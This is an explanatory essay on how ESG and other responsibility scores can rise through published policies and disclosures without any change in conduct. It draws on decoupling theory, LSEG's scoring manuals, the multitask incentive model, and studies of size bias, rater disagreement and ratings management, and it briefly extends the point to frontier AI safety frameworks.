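# When companies' responsibility scores rise but their conduct does not

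## Responsibility scores and the gap between words and conduct

A responsibility score is a published number, grade or rank for how responsibly a company behaves. The most familiar kind is the environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating, a single mark that covers matters as different as carbon emissions, working conditions and board independence. Commercial firms sell most ESG ratings. In *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products*, a staff paper of the International Capital Market Association, Pfaff and Utermarck (2026) report a survey of 14 large investors who together manage about $28 trillion. Thirteen used MSCI for ratings or data, and fewer used each of Morningstar Sustainalytics, ISS and S&P Global. Non-profit bodies also produce scores. CDP grades companies on climate change, and the Transition Pathway Initiative, an investors' project, offers its assessments free.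 Campaign groups and research institutes publish scorecards too, often on one industry or issue.

Investors are the main users of the ratings and also pay for them, whereas the borrower usually pays for a credit rating. In the survey, investors most often used outside ratings to comply with their clients' mandates and to raise problems with companies they had invested in. Some lenders have also tied the interest rate on a loan to the borrower's ESG rating, so a better rating lowers the rate, and Pfaff and Utermarck found 16 Japanese bonds whose targets included the issuer's CDP climate score. A finance director with a loan tied to a rating has a reason to want a higher score whatever happens to emissions.

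Each company's overall score combines many criteria. ISS applies about 100 indicators to each company, roughly three-quarters of them qualitative. S&P Global scores about 110 questions, partly from a questionnaire that companies fill in. Raters also read annual reports, sustainability reports, websites and the news, and most weight the results by industry. Their results differ considerably. In early 2026, the bank Goldman Sachs was in the second of MSCI's seven bands, on the ninth of ISS's twelve steps, and at 44 out of 100 with S&P Global.

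Some of that spread comes from raters measuring different things. MSCI says its ratings measure how well a company can withstand ESG risks to its own finances, and warns that they are not "a general measure of corporate 'goodness'". So a company can hold a high MSCI grade and still do a good deal of harm, provided the harm does not threaten its profits. This can happen even if the company has not said one thing and done another. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has had direct responsibility for ESG raters in the EU since 2 July 2026, according to *ESG Ratings Regulation*, a notice from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. This will not remove the differences, because the new rules require raters to disclose their methods but still let them choose which methods to use.

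### Document items and outcome items

A construction company's rating might include a criterion for publishing a health and safety policy with a named director in charge. This is a document item, a criterion that a company can meet by publishing a policy, report, target or description of its governance. A criterion that rewards a low rate of injuries per million hours worked is an outcome item, because it depends on measured results. Whether a criterion is a document or outcome item depends on how the company earns the points. If a rater gives credit for disclosing the injury rate, whether high or low, the criterion is still a document item.

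Now suppose the company publishes the policy and its score goes up at the next review, but for the following five years nothing changes on the building sites and the injury rate stays the same. The higher score is a symbolic gain, meaning a rise in a responsibility score with no matching improvement in practice or outcomes.

Five years is a long time to wait for results, though, and a small company's injury rate might halve or double by luck, so raters have practical reasons to rely on documents. According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the OECD's *Behind ESG ratings*, 68% of the metrics in major ESG ratings capture self-reported policies and activities.

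Whether a reader can learn anything from a document item depends partly on which companies can afford to meet it. In *The Means and End of Greenwash*, a review of research on misleading environmental claims, Lyon and Montgomery (2015) draw on an argument from economics that a costly action separates good companies from bad ones only if it costs the good ones sufficiently less. If a careless builder can publish the same safety policy as a careful one, for the same consultant's fee, both will publish it. A sceptical reader is not exactly fooled, but cannot use the policy to tell the two builders apart.

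### Where the idea of decoupling comes from

Organisation theorists use the word decoupling for a lasting gap between what an organisation formally says or adopts and what it does or achieves. The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Researchers who studied organisations up close had kept finding rules that staff broke and decisions that nobody carried out. These findings did not fit the standard account, which descends from Max Weber and held that organisations build departments, rules and programmes because these coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan asked why organisations kept adding formal structure if it did so little to control the work.

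Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy. Lawmakers, courts, professions and the public share ideas about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department, a research unit or a safety programme. An organisation that adopts these looks competent and careful, which attracts resources and helps to fend off charges of negligence. According to Meyer and Rowan, this happens whether or not the new department is useful.

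An organisation's formal structure can conflict with its daily work because general rules fit particular cases badly and rules from different sources contradict each other. The organisation could refuse to follow the rules, but it would lose the support that comes with them. It could admit that its structure does not suit its work, but it would then lose its legitimacy. It could promise reform, but that would concede that the present structure is inadequate. It is easier to keep the structure, leave the work unchanged and avoid looking too closely at how well the two fit together.

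This is decoupling in its original sense. Managers delegate to professionals and inspect very little, goals become vague, and data on results disappear from view. In the article's example, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. The arrangement depends on a "logic of confidence", in which staff and outsiders assume that everyone is doing the job properly and tactfully overlook signs to the contrary.

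Meyer and Rowan thought that committed staff in decoupled organisations often make things work informally, behind the official structure, and they did not see these organisations as idle or corrupt. They expected decoupling to vary between organisations. Schools rely much more on formal credentials than car makers do, because a high school graduate is harder to discredit than a car, which customers and governments can inspect and a court can condemn. Their article is theoretical; it draws on illustrations and earlier fieldwork but does not test its propositions. It gives good reason to expect gaps between structure and work, especially where results are hard to judge, but does not estimate how common or wide they are.

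### Policies that nobody carries out, and policies that do not work

Later researchers mostly took decoupling to mean that an organisation had a policy and ignored it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this reading hid another form, which they considered more common and more consequential.

A policy-practice gap exists when an organisation does not carry out its stated policy. Lyon and Montgomery give the example of a sustainability department with too few staff and little influence inside the company. The construction company has such a gap if its policy requires weekly site inspections and nobody does them.

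A means-ends gap exists when an organisation carries out a policy but the policy fails to produce its intended result. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nestlé, which made real efforts to build a system for monitoring and remedying child labour in its supply chain, including local training. Many years later, the system had still not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms.

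Bromley and Powell link the second form to the growth of monitoring. Demands for accountability push organisations to follow their own policies, which narrows the gap between policy and practice. But where the link between a practice and its result is unclear, more monitoring mostly creates more things to monitor. Internal structures become more complicated, organisations reform continually, and they often divert resources from their core goal. A company in this position may spend more on responsibility every year without behaving more responsibly.

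The difference affects what someone checking a score can detect. An auditor who visits the building sites can discover that the weekly inspections never happen. But the auditor may find nothing wrong at a company that inspects every site weekly and checks that everyone is wearing a hard hat, even though most of its injuries still come from falls.

Athanasopoulou and colleagues compared four multinationals, using 81 interviews and 70 documents. The two companies with small means-ends gaps studied conditions in each place where they worked and adapted their practices to them. The two with large gaps had concentrated on making their practices uniform across the company. Uniform practices are much easier for outsiders to evaluate, so a rater who rewards consistent company-wide policies could reward the less effective method. A study of four companies cannot establish this, particularly when it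 measures success by the perceptions of managers and intended beneficiaries, but it does give a reason not to assume that the policy that is easiest to score also works.

A gap between policy and practice can also close over time, when a company later acts on a policy it had at first only stated. This is called recoupling. It makes a recent rise in a score hard to judge, because a gain that looks symbolic in its first year may be followed by a change in conduct.

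### Lying, greenwashing and true statements

A company can decouple its words from its conduct without anyone lying, since a lie requires a speaker who believes the statement is false, and the company may have no such speaker. In *Faking it or muddling through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap could be intentional, but it could also arise without anyone intending it.

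Greenwashing is a more closely related concept. Lyon and Montgomery define it as communication that misleads people into overly positive beliefs about an organisation's environmental performance, practices or products. ESMA's *Final Report on Greenwashing* (2024) uses a similar definition for finance, covering sustainability claims that do not "clearly and fairly reflect" the underlying sustainability profile of an entity, financial product or financial service. Neither definition requires an intent to mislead.

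Greenwashing happens in communication, whereas decoupling is a condition of the organisation. The two often occur together, and Lyon and Montgomery list decoupling among the ways in which companies mislead, but either can occur without the other. A company that prints its unchanged injury rate next to its new safety policy has a gap between policy and conduct but doesn't mislead anyone about it. Shell once used a picture of flowers sprouting from a smokestack, until the British environment department forced the company to withdraw it. A picture like that can mislead even if the company has no policy to fall short of.

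Even a true statement can mislead readers about a company's conduct. "We have trained every site manager in our new safety policy" may be accurate, but most people who read it will infer that the sites are safer. A rater who awards points for the training makes that inference for them. Someone who sees only the total score can't tell how much of it is based on measured safety and how much on the assumption that training works.

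### AI safety frameworks

In AI the central document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. In May 2024, at the time of a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France. The text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits the signatories to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how they will keep risks below them and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. The signatories were to publish a framework to "demonstrate" that they had kept these commitments. The commitments are voluntary, and companies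 may change their approach if they publicly explain why. More companies had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Regulators' case files cannot show how often a rise in a responsibility score is only symbolic. ESMA reported in 2024 that national authorities had detected few instances of greenwashing, and offered explanations ranging from thin resources and poor data to early success in preventing it. That leaves the question of what evidence would reveal a symbolic gain, since a company can pass an audit of its practices and still miss its goals. AI is a particularly hard case because the harms that safety frameworks address are severe and, with luck, rare. A construction company at least has an injury rate, however noisy. But we would expect a year without a catastrophe from an AI developer with an excellent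 framework, and very probably from one with a poor framework too.

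## How a score built from documents works

The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) sells two ESG scores and explains each in a public manual, in enough detail for a reader to trace how a policy on a company's website affects its final grade. The older score covers more than 16,000 listed companies and grew out of ASSET4, a database LSEG acquired when it bought the data firm Refinitiv. The newer score dates from March 2026. For both, LSEG follows the usual steps of choosing criteria, collecting evidence about each company, scoring every item, weighting the results and adding them up. At each step, a company's written statements can take the place of actual achievements.

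### Choosing criteria and collecting evidence

*LSEG ESG Scores Methodology* (LSEG, 2026), the manual for the newer score, describes about 220 indicators grouped into 12 themes. Only 22 of them require a company to reach some standard of performance. Several of the 22 concern governance, such as giving shareholders 28 days' notice of the annual meeting, and 13 are closer to outcomes, such as injuries, fines and water use. A company earns most of the other points by publishing a policy or a figure. LSEG openly presents the score as an assessment of a company's "policies, systems and processes" for managing risk.

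Other large raters also lean towards documents. For its 2025 review, the OECD classified more than 2,000 metrics from eight rating products. According to Mirova's summary, 68% of the metrics cover policies and activities, while 30% measure outputs such as emissions, accidents or pay gaps. Only 17% of all the metrics are quantitative measures of outputs. The products use an average of more than 20 metrics for corporate governance, but fewer than five each for biodiversity and community relations. The number of metrics for greenhouse gas emissions ranges from one to 47 across the products.

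Scores for working conditions rely even more on what companies report about themselves. Electronics Watch, a group that campaigns for workers in supply chains, says in its commentary *The limitations of ESG data* (2025) that companies themselves report more than 80% of the data on labour and human rights. The OECD found no metric of social performance in supply chains that came from anyone other than the companies.

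Raters have good reasons to rely on documents. Documents are cheap to collect. LSEG's data staff read what companies publish, using software that suggests relevant passages, and sending inspectors to 16,000 companies would cost far more. Policies are also easier to compare across industries, since a bank and a mine can both have a human rights policy but their accident rates have little in common. Raters can also assess a policy without the long wait for its results. For climate, LSEG adds that plans and targets show what managers intend, which may help investors find companies that have not yet cut emissions but are well placed to do so.

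*Rate the Raters 2025* (2025), a report on the industry by the consultancy ERM, distinguishes between raters that require data directly from companies and raters that collect public information and invite companies to review it. The first group may learn more, but its information still comes from the companies. LSEG belongs to the second group and uses neither estimates nor private information, so even its outcome items depend on what companies choose to publish.

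### What one policy earns

In its manual for the older score, *LSEG D&A ESG Scores Methodology*, LSEG (2026) works through an example with anonymised water utilities. LSEG compares each company with others in its industry and scores each item by rank:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{companies with a worse value} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{companies with the same value})}{\text{companies with any value}}$$

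Of 12 utilities, five had published an emissions policy. Each of the five scored (7 + 2.5)/12, or 0.79, where 7 is the number of utilities without a published policy and 2.5 is half the number with one, including the company being scored. The other seven scored zero, whether they lacked a policy or had one but published nothing about it.

Eleven of the utilities had also published a figure for carbon emissions. The lowest emitter scored 0.95 on that item, the third-lowest 0.77 and the highest 0.05. Publishing an emissions policy therefore raised a utility's total slightly more than having the third-lowest emissions of the eleven. A utility that did not publish its emissions got no score on the item, so its total gained slightly less than the highest emitter's.

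LSEG then adds up the items in each category. One of the utilities gets 6.43 points across 13 items in the "emissions" category. Its carbon emissions, which were low for the industry, contributed 0.83 points. The other 5.6 points, or 87%, came from seven yes-or-no items, including an emissions policy, an emissions target, waste reduction initiatives and environmental partnerships. This is only an illustration, which LSEG chose to show how the score works.

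Ranking limits how far all the companies' scores can rise together. If all 12 utilities published an emissions policy, each would score 0.5 on the item, and the five that already had one would lose points without changing anything. But if 11 published a policy and one did not publish one, that company would still score zero, so the pressure to publish remains.

The newer LSEG score has no such limit on most items, because a company gets one point for meeting an indicator and zero for missing it, however many others meet it. A company earns a point for disclosing what share of its operations has a certified safety management system, and another if the share is 100%. It earns the performance point on injuries only if its injury rate is in the best quarter of its peers. A company with a very high injury rate gets zero on that item, the same as a company that publishes no rate. With few exceptions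 (the heaviest carbon emitters can lose a point from their climate score), disclosing bad figures cannot lower a company's score.

LSEG has tried to guard against greenwashing by capping scores. In 11 of the 12 themes, a company cannot score above three out of five unless it meets a particular requirement. For health and safety, the requirement is two years without an employee death, which is a demanding measure of outcomes. But for six of the other themes, a company can meet the requirement with a target or an assessment, such as a target for water use or an assessment of corruption risk. For those six, the cap ensures that a high-scoring company has one especially important document, but does little to establish what the company did with it.

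### Weighting and adding up

Within each theme of the newer score, every indicator counts equally, and LSEG converts the number of indicators a company meets into a theme score. In the theme for energy and resource use, for example, a company scores three if it meets six or seven indicators, and four if it meets eight, including a target for energy efficiency. The other indicators can be any combination, so a company that misses one for low energy use can make up for it with one more disclosure.

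LSEG then weights the themes by how much they matter in each industry, which brings real-world harm back into the score to some extent. In the older score, the weight on emissions depends on how much a typical company in the industry emits. But for themes such as human rights and data privacy, LSEG sets the weight by how many companies in the industry disclose the relevant item, compared with other industries. It does the same for health and safety, where the item is working days lost. LSEG treats disclosure as a sign that a theme is relevant, which may often be right, but a dangerous industry whose companies rarely report lost days will get a low weight for safety.

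For the older score, LSEG also offers a combined version that takes account of scandals in the news. If a company's record on controversies is worse than its ESG score, LSEG averages the two. One utility in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.44 as a result. Bad conduct can therefore lower a company's score when journalists report it, but the adjustment can miss bad conduct at companies they have not examined. *ESG Metrics Not Sufficient*, a trade-press article in Sustainable Investor on the OECD review, reports that a company may have few controversies because it manages its risks well or because the public has paid it little attention.

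As Mirova points out, the OECD counted metrics and did not examine how raters weight them. A rater could use 68 document items and 32 outcome items and still give the outcome items most of the weight. The OECD's 68% figure therefore does not measure how much of a company's score comes from documents.

### The arithmetic of a symbolic gain

Suppose that we do know the weights. A simple score then has the form

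$$S = w_D D + w_O O$$

where $D$ is the share of the available document points that a company has earned, $O$ is the share of the outcome points, and $w_D$ and $w_O$ are the most points it can get for each. Take an invented rater who offers 68 points for documents and 32 for outcomes, and a construction company that has earned 30% of the first and 50% of the second:

$$S = 68 \times 0.30 + 32 \times 0.50 = 20.4 + 16 = 36.4$$

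The company hires a consultant and publishes a set of policies and targets. It now earns 80% of the document points, although nothing has changed on its building sites.

$$S = 68 \times 0.80 + 32 \times 0.50 = 54.4 + 16 = 70.4$$

Its score has almost doubled. Had it left its documents alone and achieved perfect outcomes instead, it would have scored only 52.4.

Costs make the difference larger. A company that wants points will spend first where each euro adds the most to its score. It will therefore start with documents whenever $w_D/c_D$ is greater than $w_O/c_O$, where $c_D$ and $c_O$ are the costs of raising $D$ and $O$ by one percentage point. Suppose $c_D$ is 10,000 euros and $c_O$ is 100,000 euros, because safer sites need new equipment and slower work. Then a euro spent on documents adds about 21 times as many points as a euro spent on safety.

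If the weights were reversed, so that outcomes carried 68 points and documents 32, documents would still earn nearly five times as many points per euro, and the company would still begin with them. However, the same set of new policies would now raise its score by 16 points instead of 34. Once the company has earned every document point, it can raise its score further only through outcomes. Purely symbolic gains therefore have a limit, which is lower when the rater gives documents less weight.

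The formula describes a company that cares only about its score, and few companies are like that. Many would pay for safer sites anyway, because accidents are expensive or because their managers don't want people to get hurt. Changes in raters' criteria help to show how far companies really follow the points.

### When effort moves to the measured task

In the example, the building sites stay as dangerous as before. They could become more dangerous if the company takes time and money from safety to work on its documents. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives economists a standard model of this problem, applied to pay. One of its main examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill students in basic skills and drop whatever the tests left out,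 such as curiosity and creative thinking.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an employer who wants effort on two tasks but can measure only the first. The best strength of reward for the measured task, $\alpha_1$, is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. The denominator reduces the reward when measurement is noisy ($\sigma^2$) and the worker dislikes risk ($r$). $C_{12}$ describes how work on one task affects the burden of the other. If it is positive, work on one task makes the other more burdensome, and the employer should reward the measured task less because a larger reward draws effort away from the other. If it is negative, work on one task makes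 the other less burdensome, and the employer should reward the measured task more.

In an extreme case, it is best to pay no bonus at all, even for something that can be measured perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a builder renovating a house, whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose care is not. They assume that the job is worthless without some care, and that an hour spent on speed is as tiring as an hour spent on care. Any bonus for finishing on time then leads the builder to put every hour into speed. With a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to favour either and is willing to divide the time as the owner asks.

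A rater's position is similar in that investors reward the company, document items are easy to measure, and conduct is hard to measure. It differs in that outcomes are usually measurable to some degree, and writing a policy takes much less effort than teaching a class. A large company can publish 20 policies without taking anyone off a building site. These differences make worse conduct, which the model predicts, less likely here than the flat conduct of the worked example, which only requires that documents be easy to produce.

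The effect of rewarding documents also depends on whether producing them makes conduct easier or harder to improve. A company that wants credit for publishing its injury rate has to record its injuries, and it may learn from the records that most of them happen on ladders. In that case, the document makes the sites easier to improve, $C_{12}$ is negative, and rewarding disclosure is a sensible way to get safer sites. A policy that a consultant writes and nobody on site reads has no such benefit. Raters who give one point for each document ignore this difference.

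Holmstrom and Milgrom propose splitting the tasks between workers and giving strong incentives to the one whose work is easy to measure. Many companies already have a similar arrangement, in which a sustainability team prepares the reports and site managers run the sites. This may well protect the site managers from distraction. It also means the reporting team can raise the score by doing its job very well, without the site managers noticing.

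### Company size and missing data

Writing a policy costs roughly the same whether it covers 50 workers or 50,000, so documents are cheaper for large companies relative to their size (a lower $c_D$ in the formula). A small builder with an excellent safety record and no sustainability report might earn 90% of the outcome points but only 10% of the document points. The invented rater would give it 35.6, about half the score of the large company whose sites are much less safe.

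Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel (2019), in *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score*, found that ASSET4 scores were higher for larger companies, companies with more resources for providing data, and companies with more data available. These are correlations, and large companies may also be better run or more closely watched. But the link with data availability is what one would expect if scores partly reward the ability to report.

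Refinitiv later said that it had minimised the bias towards large companies. Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel (2023) repeated the test on Refinitiv's new database in *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* and still found the bias. According to Mirova's summary of the study, *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*, the bias had grown since 2019.

In its 2026 manual, LSEG still describes the score as having "minimal company size and transparency biases". The size correction it describes applies to controversies. Because large companies attract more news coverage, LSEG treats a scandal at a large company as a third as severe as one at a small company. That may be fair, but it helps large companies, which already have an advantage in the scoring of documents. LSEG also excludes small companies when it calculates the weights, because they report less, but then applies those weights to them.

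Counting missing data as zero makes the problem worse, because readers cannot tell whether a low score means that a company behaves badly or that it has published little. *Environmental, Social, Governance scores and the Missing pillar*, a study of Refinitiv data, proposes a separate "missing" score alongside the environmental, social and governance ones, so that investors do not exclude a company merely because its information is missing.

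Raters could instead estimate missing figures or leave them out of the calculation. But estimates can be wrong, and leaving items out would give companies with bad figures a reason to withhold them. Counting missing items as zero encourages disclosure, but it also means that a score can jump when a company first publishes its figures, even on outcome items. A builder whose injury rate has always been low gains points in the year it first reports the rate, which makes its score more accurate even though its sites are no safer.

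### Why raters disagree

Raters often reach different conclusions about the same company, even if they mostly read the same published documents. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six large raters and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99. The six raters agreed least on governance, where the correlation was 0.30, although raters tend to have the most metrics for that topic.

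To find out why raters disagree, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 65 common categories, such as labour practices, and estimated how each rater combined them. This let them separate three sources of disagreement. Raters may cover different topics (scope), use different indicators for the same topic (measurement), or give the topics different importance (weight). Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The sorting involved judgement, but an alternative set of categories gave almost the same results.

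Raters disagree mainly about how to tell whether a company treats its workers well, and much less about how important that is. If one rater checks for a code of conduct and another counts court cases, a company that publishes a code will rise with the first but not with the second. Some of the disagreement also comes from what Berg and colleagues call a rater effect, where a company that does well in one of a rater's categories tends to do well in that rater's other categories too. They suggest this may be because raters usually assign analysts to companies rather than topics, so an analyst's general impression of a company influences every item they score.

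Weights can matter for symbolic gains even though they account for only 6% of the disagreement among raters, which is what Berg and colleagues set out to explain. If all six raters gave documents the same heavy weight, weight would contribute nothing to their disagreement, but a company could still raise all six scores by publishing more.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), writing in *EconPol Forum*, oppose standardising the ratings to reduce the confusion, because doing so would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate and would discourage the search for a better one. At present, a company that wants to look good to every investor has to satisfy several raters with different indicators, some of which are outcomes. Under a single standard, it would only have to write the documents on one list.

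## What firms do when the scoring criteria change

If a rater doubles the weight on having a water policy, the policy adds twice as much to a company's score, even though it costs no more to write and the company uses as much water as before. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024) used changes of this kind in their working paper *ESG Ratings Management* to find out whether companies respond, how quickly, and whether anything changes besides the score. This is a more direct test than comparing high scorers with low scorers, because the change comes from the rater and not from something the company was already doing.

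### One company, one criterion, one month

The data come from Sustainalytics, which updated its ratings every month from August 2009 to September 2019. It gave each company a raw score from 0 to 100 on about 60 of 163 criteria, such as a formal environmental policy, carbon intensity and employee turnover. The company's total was a weighted sum of these scores. Cornaggia and Cornaggia kept only companies that Sustainalytics rated in every month, and left out banks, insurers and utilities because they face special regulation. That left 300 companies and nearly 1.8 million observations, each one company's raw score on one criterion in one month. Sustainalytics raised a weight in about 27,700 cases and cut one in about 23,700.

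They then estimated this equation:

$$R_{i,c,t} = \beta W_{i,c,t} + \gamma_1 W_{i,c,t-1} + \gamma_2 W_{i,c,t+1} + \mu_{i,c} + \mu_{i,t} + \mu_{c,t} + \varepsilon_{i,c,t}$$

$R$ is the raw score of company $i$ on criterion $c$ in month $t$, and $W$ is the weight of that criterion for that company. The coefficient of interest is $\beta$, and the $\gamma$ terms account for the weight in the months just before and after. The $\mu$ terms are sets of fixed effects, each addressing a different concern by removing whatever is common to observations that share a particular pair of labels.

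The company-criterion effects ($\mu_{i,c}$) remove lasting differences, such as a mining company's consistently high score on its safety policy. The company-month effects ($\mu_{i,t}$) remove anything that raises a company's scores on all criteria at once. Scores at Sustainalytics drifted upwards over the decade, and a company that hires a better reporting team might score higher on every criterion, whatever the weights. The criterion-month effects ($\mu_{c,t}$) remove anything that raises all companies' scores on one topic, such as a public campaign for more women on boards. The remaining variation is in how much a company's score on one criterion rose relative to its other criteria and to other companies. This variation can be used to estimate the effect of the weights only because the same criterion can carry different weights at different companies.

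The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.90, so each additional percentage point of weight was associated with a raw score 0.9 points higher in the same month. Cornaggia and Cornaggia describe this as about 14% of a typical change, by which they mean the standard deviation of monthly changes, 6.56 points. In most months, though, a raw score does not change at all. A full percentage point is also a large increase in a criterion's weight, since the average weight was only 1.6%. When Sustainalytics raised a weight, it added 0.44 percentage points on average, and the average raw score rose from 46.2 to 47.2.

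Sustainalytics used only 17 different values for raw scores, most often 0 and 100, so hardly any company can have gained exactly one point. An average gain of one point could mean that one company in 25 rose by 25 points and the others did not change. An extra point on a criterion with a weight of 2% adds only 0.02 points to a total score out of 100.

It is also unclear whether the gain lasts. In the same equation, the coefficients on the weight in the two neighbouring months are −0.38 and −0.44. The sum of all three coefficients implies that a permanent increase of one percentage point in the weight leaves the raw score only 0.08 points higher once those months have passed. With three or six months on either side, the sums are 0.07 and 0.05. Most of the extra coefficients are imprecise, so the gain may well persist, but the 14% figure is for the month of the change and may not hold for the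 following year.

The coefficient was positive in 10 of the 11 calendar years and statistically significant in five. Across industries, the most common estimate was around zero, but some much larger ones pulled the mean up to 1.82. For governance criteria, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Raw scores rose when weights went up but did not fall when weights went down. This makes sense if companies respond by writing policies, since they have little reason to delete a policy when it earns fewer points.

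### Incidents and toxic releases

A company can hardly cut its emissions or improve its labour relations within a month, so the speed of the response suggests that companies changed their paperwork rather than their conduct. Cornaggia and Cornaggia also looked for changes in conduct, using two sources that do not depend on what companies tell Sustainalytics.

RepRisk, a data firm, collects news of incidents that harm companies' reputations, such as spills or corruption cases. If companies had improved their conduct on the criteria that gained weight, they should have had fewer such incidents. The monthly rate of incidents did not visibly change around the time the weights changed. Cornaggia and Cornaggia then split each raw score into a part that the weight predicts and a remainder. The predicted part was not associated with fewer environmental, social or governance incidents over the next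 12 months, whether they counted all incidents equally or gave more importance to severe, novel or widely reported ones.

The other source was the Toxics Release Inventory, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency records how many pounds of toxic chemicals companies release, recycle, treat or transfer. Cornaggia and Cornaggia used only the environmental criteria and looked up to two years ahead. With all of these criteria included, the weight-driven part of the score had no significant relation to any of the seven measures in any year. When they kept only the criteria they class as performance, companies with a higher weight-driven score sent slightly fewer chemicals away for treatment or transfer two years later, with reductions of 0.003 and 0.005 of a standard deviation. Three of the 42 estimates passed the loosest conventional test of significance, and about four would be expected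 to pass by chance.

These results make a large, general improvement in conduct unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against small improvements. Cornaggia and Cornaggia predicted the raw score from the weight alone, so the "weight-driven part" is the weight on a different scale. The test in effect checks whether companies pollute less when Sustainalytics puts more weight on an environmental criterion, and many of those criteria have little to do with toxic chemicals. If a food company responded to a higher weight on sustainable farming by helping its suppliers farm better, it would be doing what the rater hoped, but its toxic releases might not change.

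### Which scores moved

Sustainalytics meant its criteria to measure preparedness, disclosure or performance, and Cornaggia and Cornaggia sorted all 163 into these groups. Firms responded most strongly to the weights on preparedness criteria, which include policies on human rights, money laundering and data privacy that a company could draft quickly. Disclosure can take longer, since a company that wants to report on its suppliers may first have to build a system for monitoring them.

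The performance group made up 60% of the observations, but it is much broader than the outcome items discussed earlier. Alongside carbon intensity and staff turnover, it includes having a corporate foundation and signing the UN Global Compact, a voluntary set of principles for business. Firms can adjust some of these quite easily, so the groups probably differ less than their labels suggest.

Between September and October 2011, Sustainalytics raised the weight on 19 of its criteria. One anonymised company's raw scores rose on only two of them, programmes to improve suppliers' environmental performance and miscellaneous programmes to reduce environmental impacts. Its raw scores also rose on three criteria whose weights had stayed the same or fallen. The largest gain, from 25 to 100, was for programmes and targets to reduce water use, whose weight had not changed. All five increases were on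 preparedness criteria.

That fits the idea that programmes and policies are the easiest things to change. But it seems more likely that someone, at the company or at Sustainalytics, went through the whole file that month than that the company was carefully targeting the criteria that had just become more valuable. A single company is little evidence, and this one was chosen to show how the data are laid out.

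### Could the rater have caused the rise?

If Sustainalytics revised how it measured a criterion when it revised the weight, raw scores would change without the company doing anything. Cornaggia and Cornaggia find that raw scores did become more volatile around weight increases, as we would expect if the measurements had changed. But they argue that new measurements should lower scores as often as they raise them, whereas the scores mostly went up.

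This is the rival explanation that they exclude least well. The criterion-month effects control for any new measurement that Sustainalytics applied to all companies alike, but not for one it introduced in a single industry together with that industry's new weights. Such a change could raise scores because an analyst who searches a company's website more thoroughly, now that the topic counts for more, may find a policy that a colleague missed. The search is much less likely to show that a policy already on file does not exist. This would also produce the largest gains on preparedness criteria, in the same month, with no change in conduct.

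Sustainalytics probably did not adapt its criteria to suit the companies. If it had, we would expect it to have dropped criteria on which companies were doing badly. Cornaggia and Cornaggia found instead that raw scores were drifting slightly upwards on the criteria it was about to drop. Those criteria had an average score of 61.5 in their last month, whereas newly introduced ones started at 47.6.

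The rater might still shift weight towards criteria on which companies were already improving. But scores rose mainly in the month of the change and not well before it, although they were already somewhat more likely to rise one month earlier. Cornaggia and Cornaggia can therefore reasonably set aside the idea that the criteria as a whole shifted in companies' favour.

Separately, there is evidence that other raters favour particular companies. Tang, Yan and Yao, in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (2025), found that companies that share an owner with a rater get higher ratings from it, partly because the owner passes on positive but immaterial information. Those with elevated initial ratings later performed worse. *Do commercial ties influence ESG ratings?* (2024), a press release, reports that after the credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P bought the ESG raters Vigeo Eiris and RobecoSAM,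 the two raters gave higher ESG ratings to companies already paying Moody's or S&P for credit ratings, by about 17% of a standard deviation.

### The draft report

Cornaggia and Cornaggia's explanation is that companies persuade the raters to raise their scores. As the last step before publishing a rating, Sustainalytics sends the company a draft report and invites comments and further information. Simon MacMahon, its head of research, has written that new information does not always change a rating "but we do listen", and that people inside companies "forcefully argue for their point of view". ISS goes further and sells companies advice on ESG matters.

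The draft report would explain why the new weight and the higher raw score appear in the same month. A company that learned from the draft, or from the discussion around it, that having a human rights policy now mattered more could send one in before publication. But Cornaggia and Cornaggia infer this from the pattern of scores and have no record of what companies sent back.

They looked for further support by testing whether companies responded more when their investors and customers paid more attention to ESG. Companies with more money from ESG funds should have had more reason to manage their ratings, and the response was generally larger where such funds held more of the shares. However, it peaked in the fourth of five groups, and the researchers call the pattern "not stark". They identified ESG funds by words such as "climate" or "ethical" in the name, and on average these funds held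 far less than 1% of a company's shares. The response was also larger among companies that earned more of their revenue in Europe, where customers and investors pay more attention to ESG. The researchers acknowledge that European regulation could also explain this, and they had to apply revenue figures from December 2022 to every year back to 2009.

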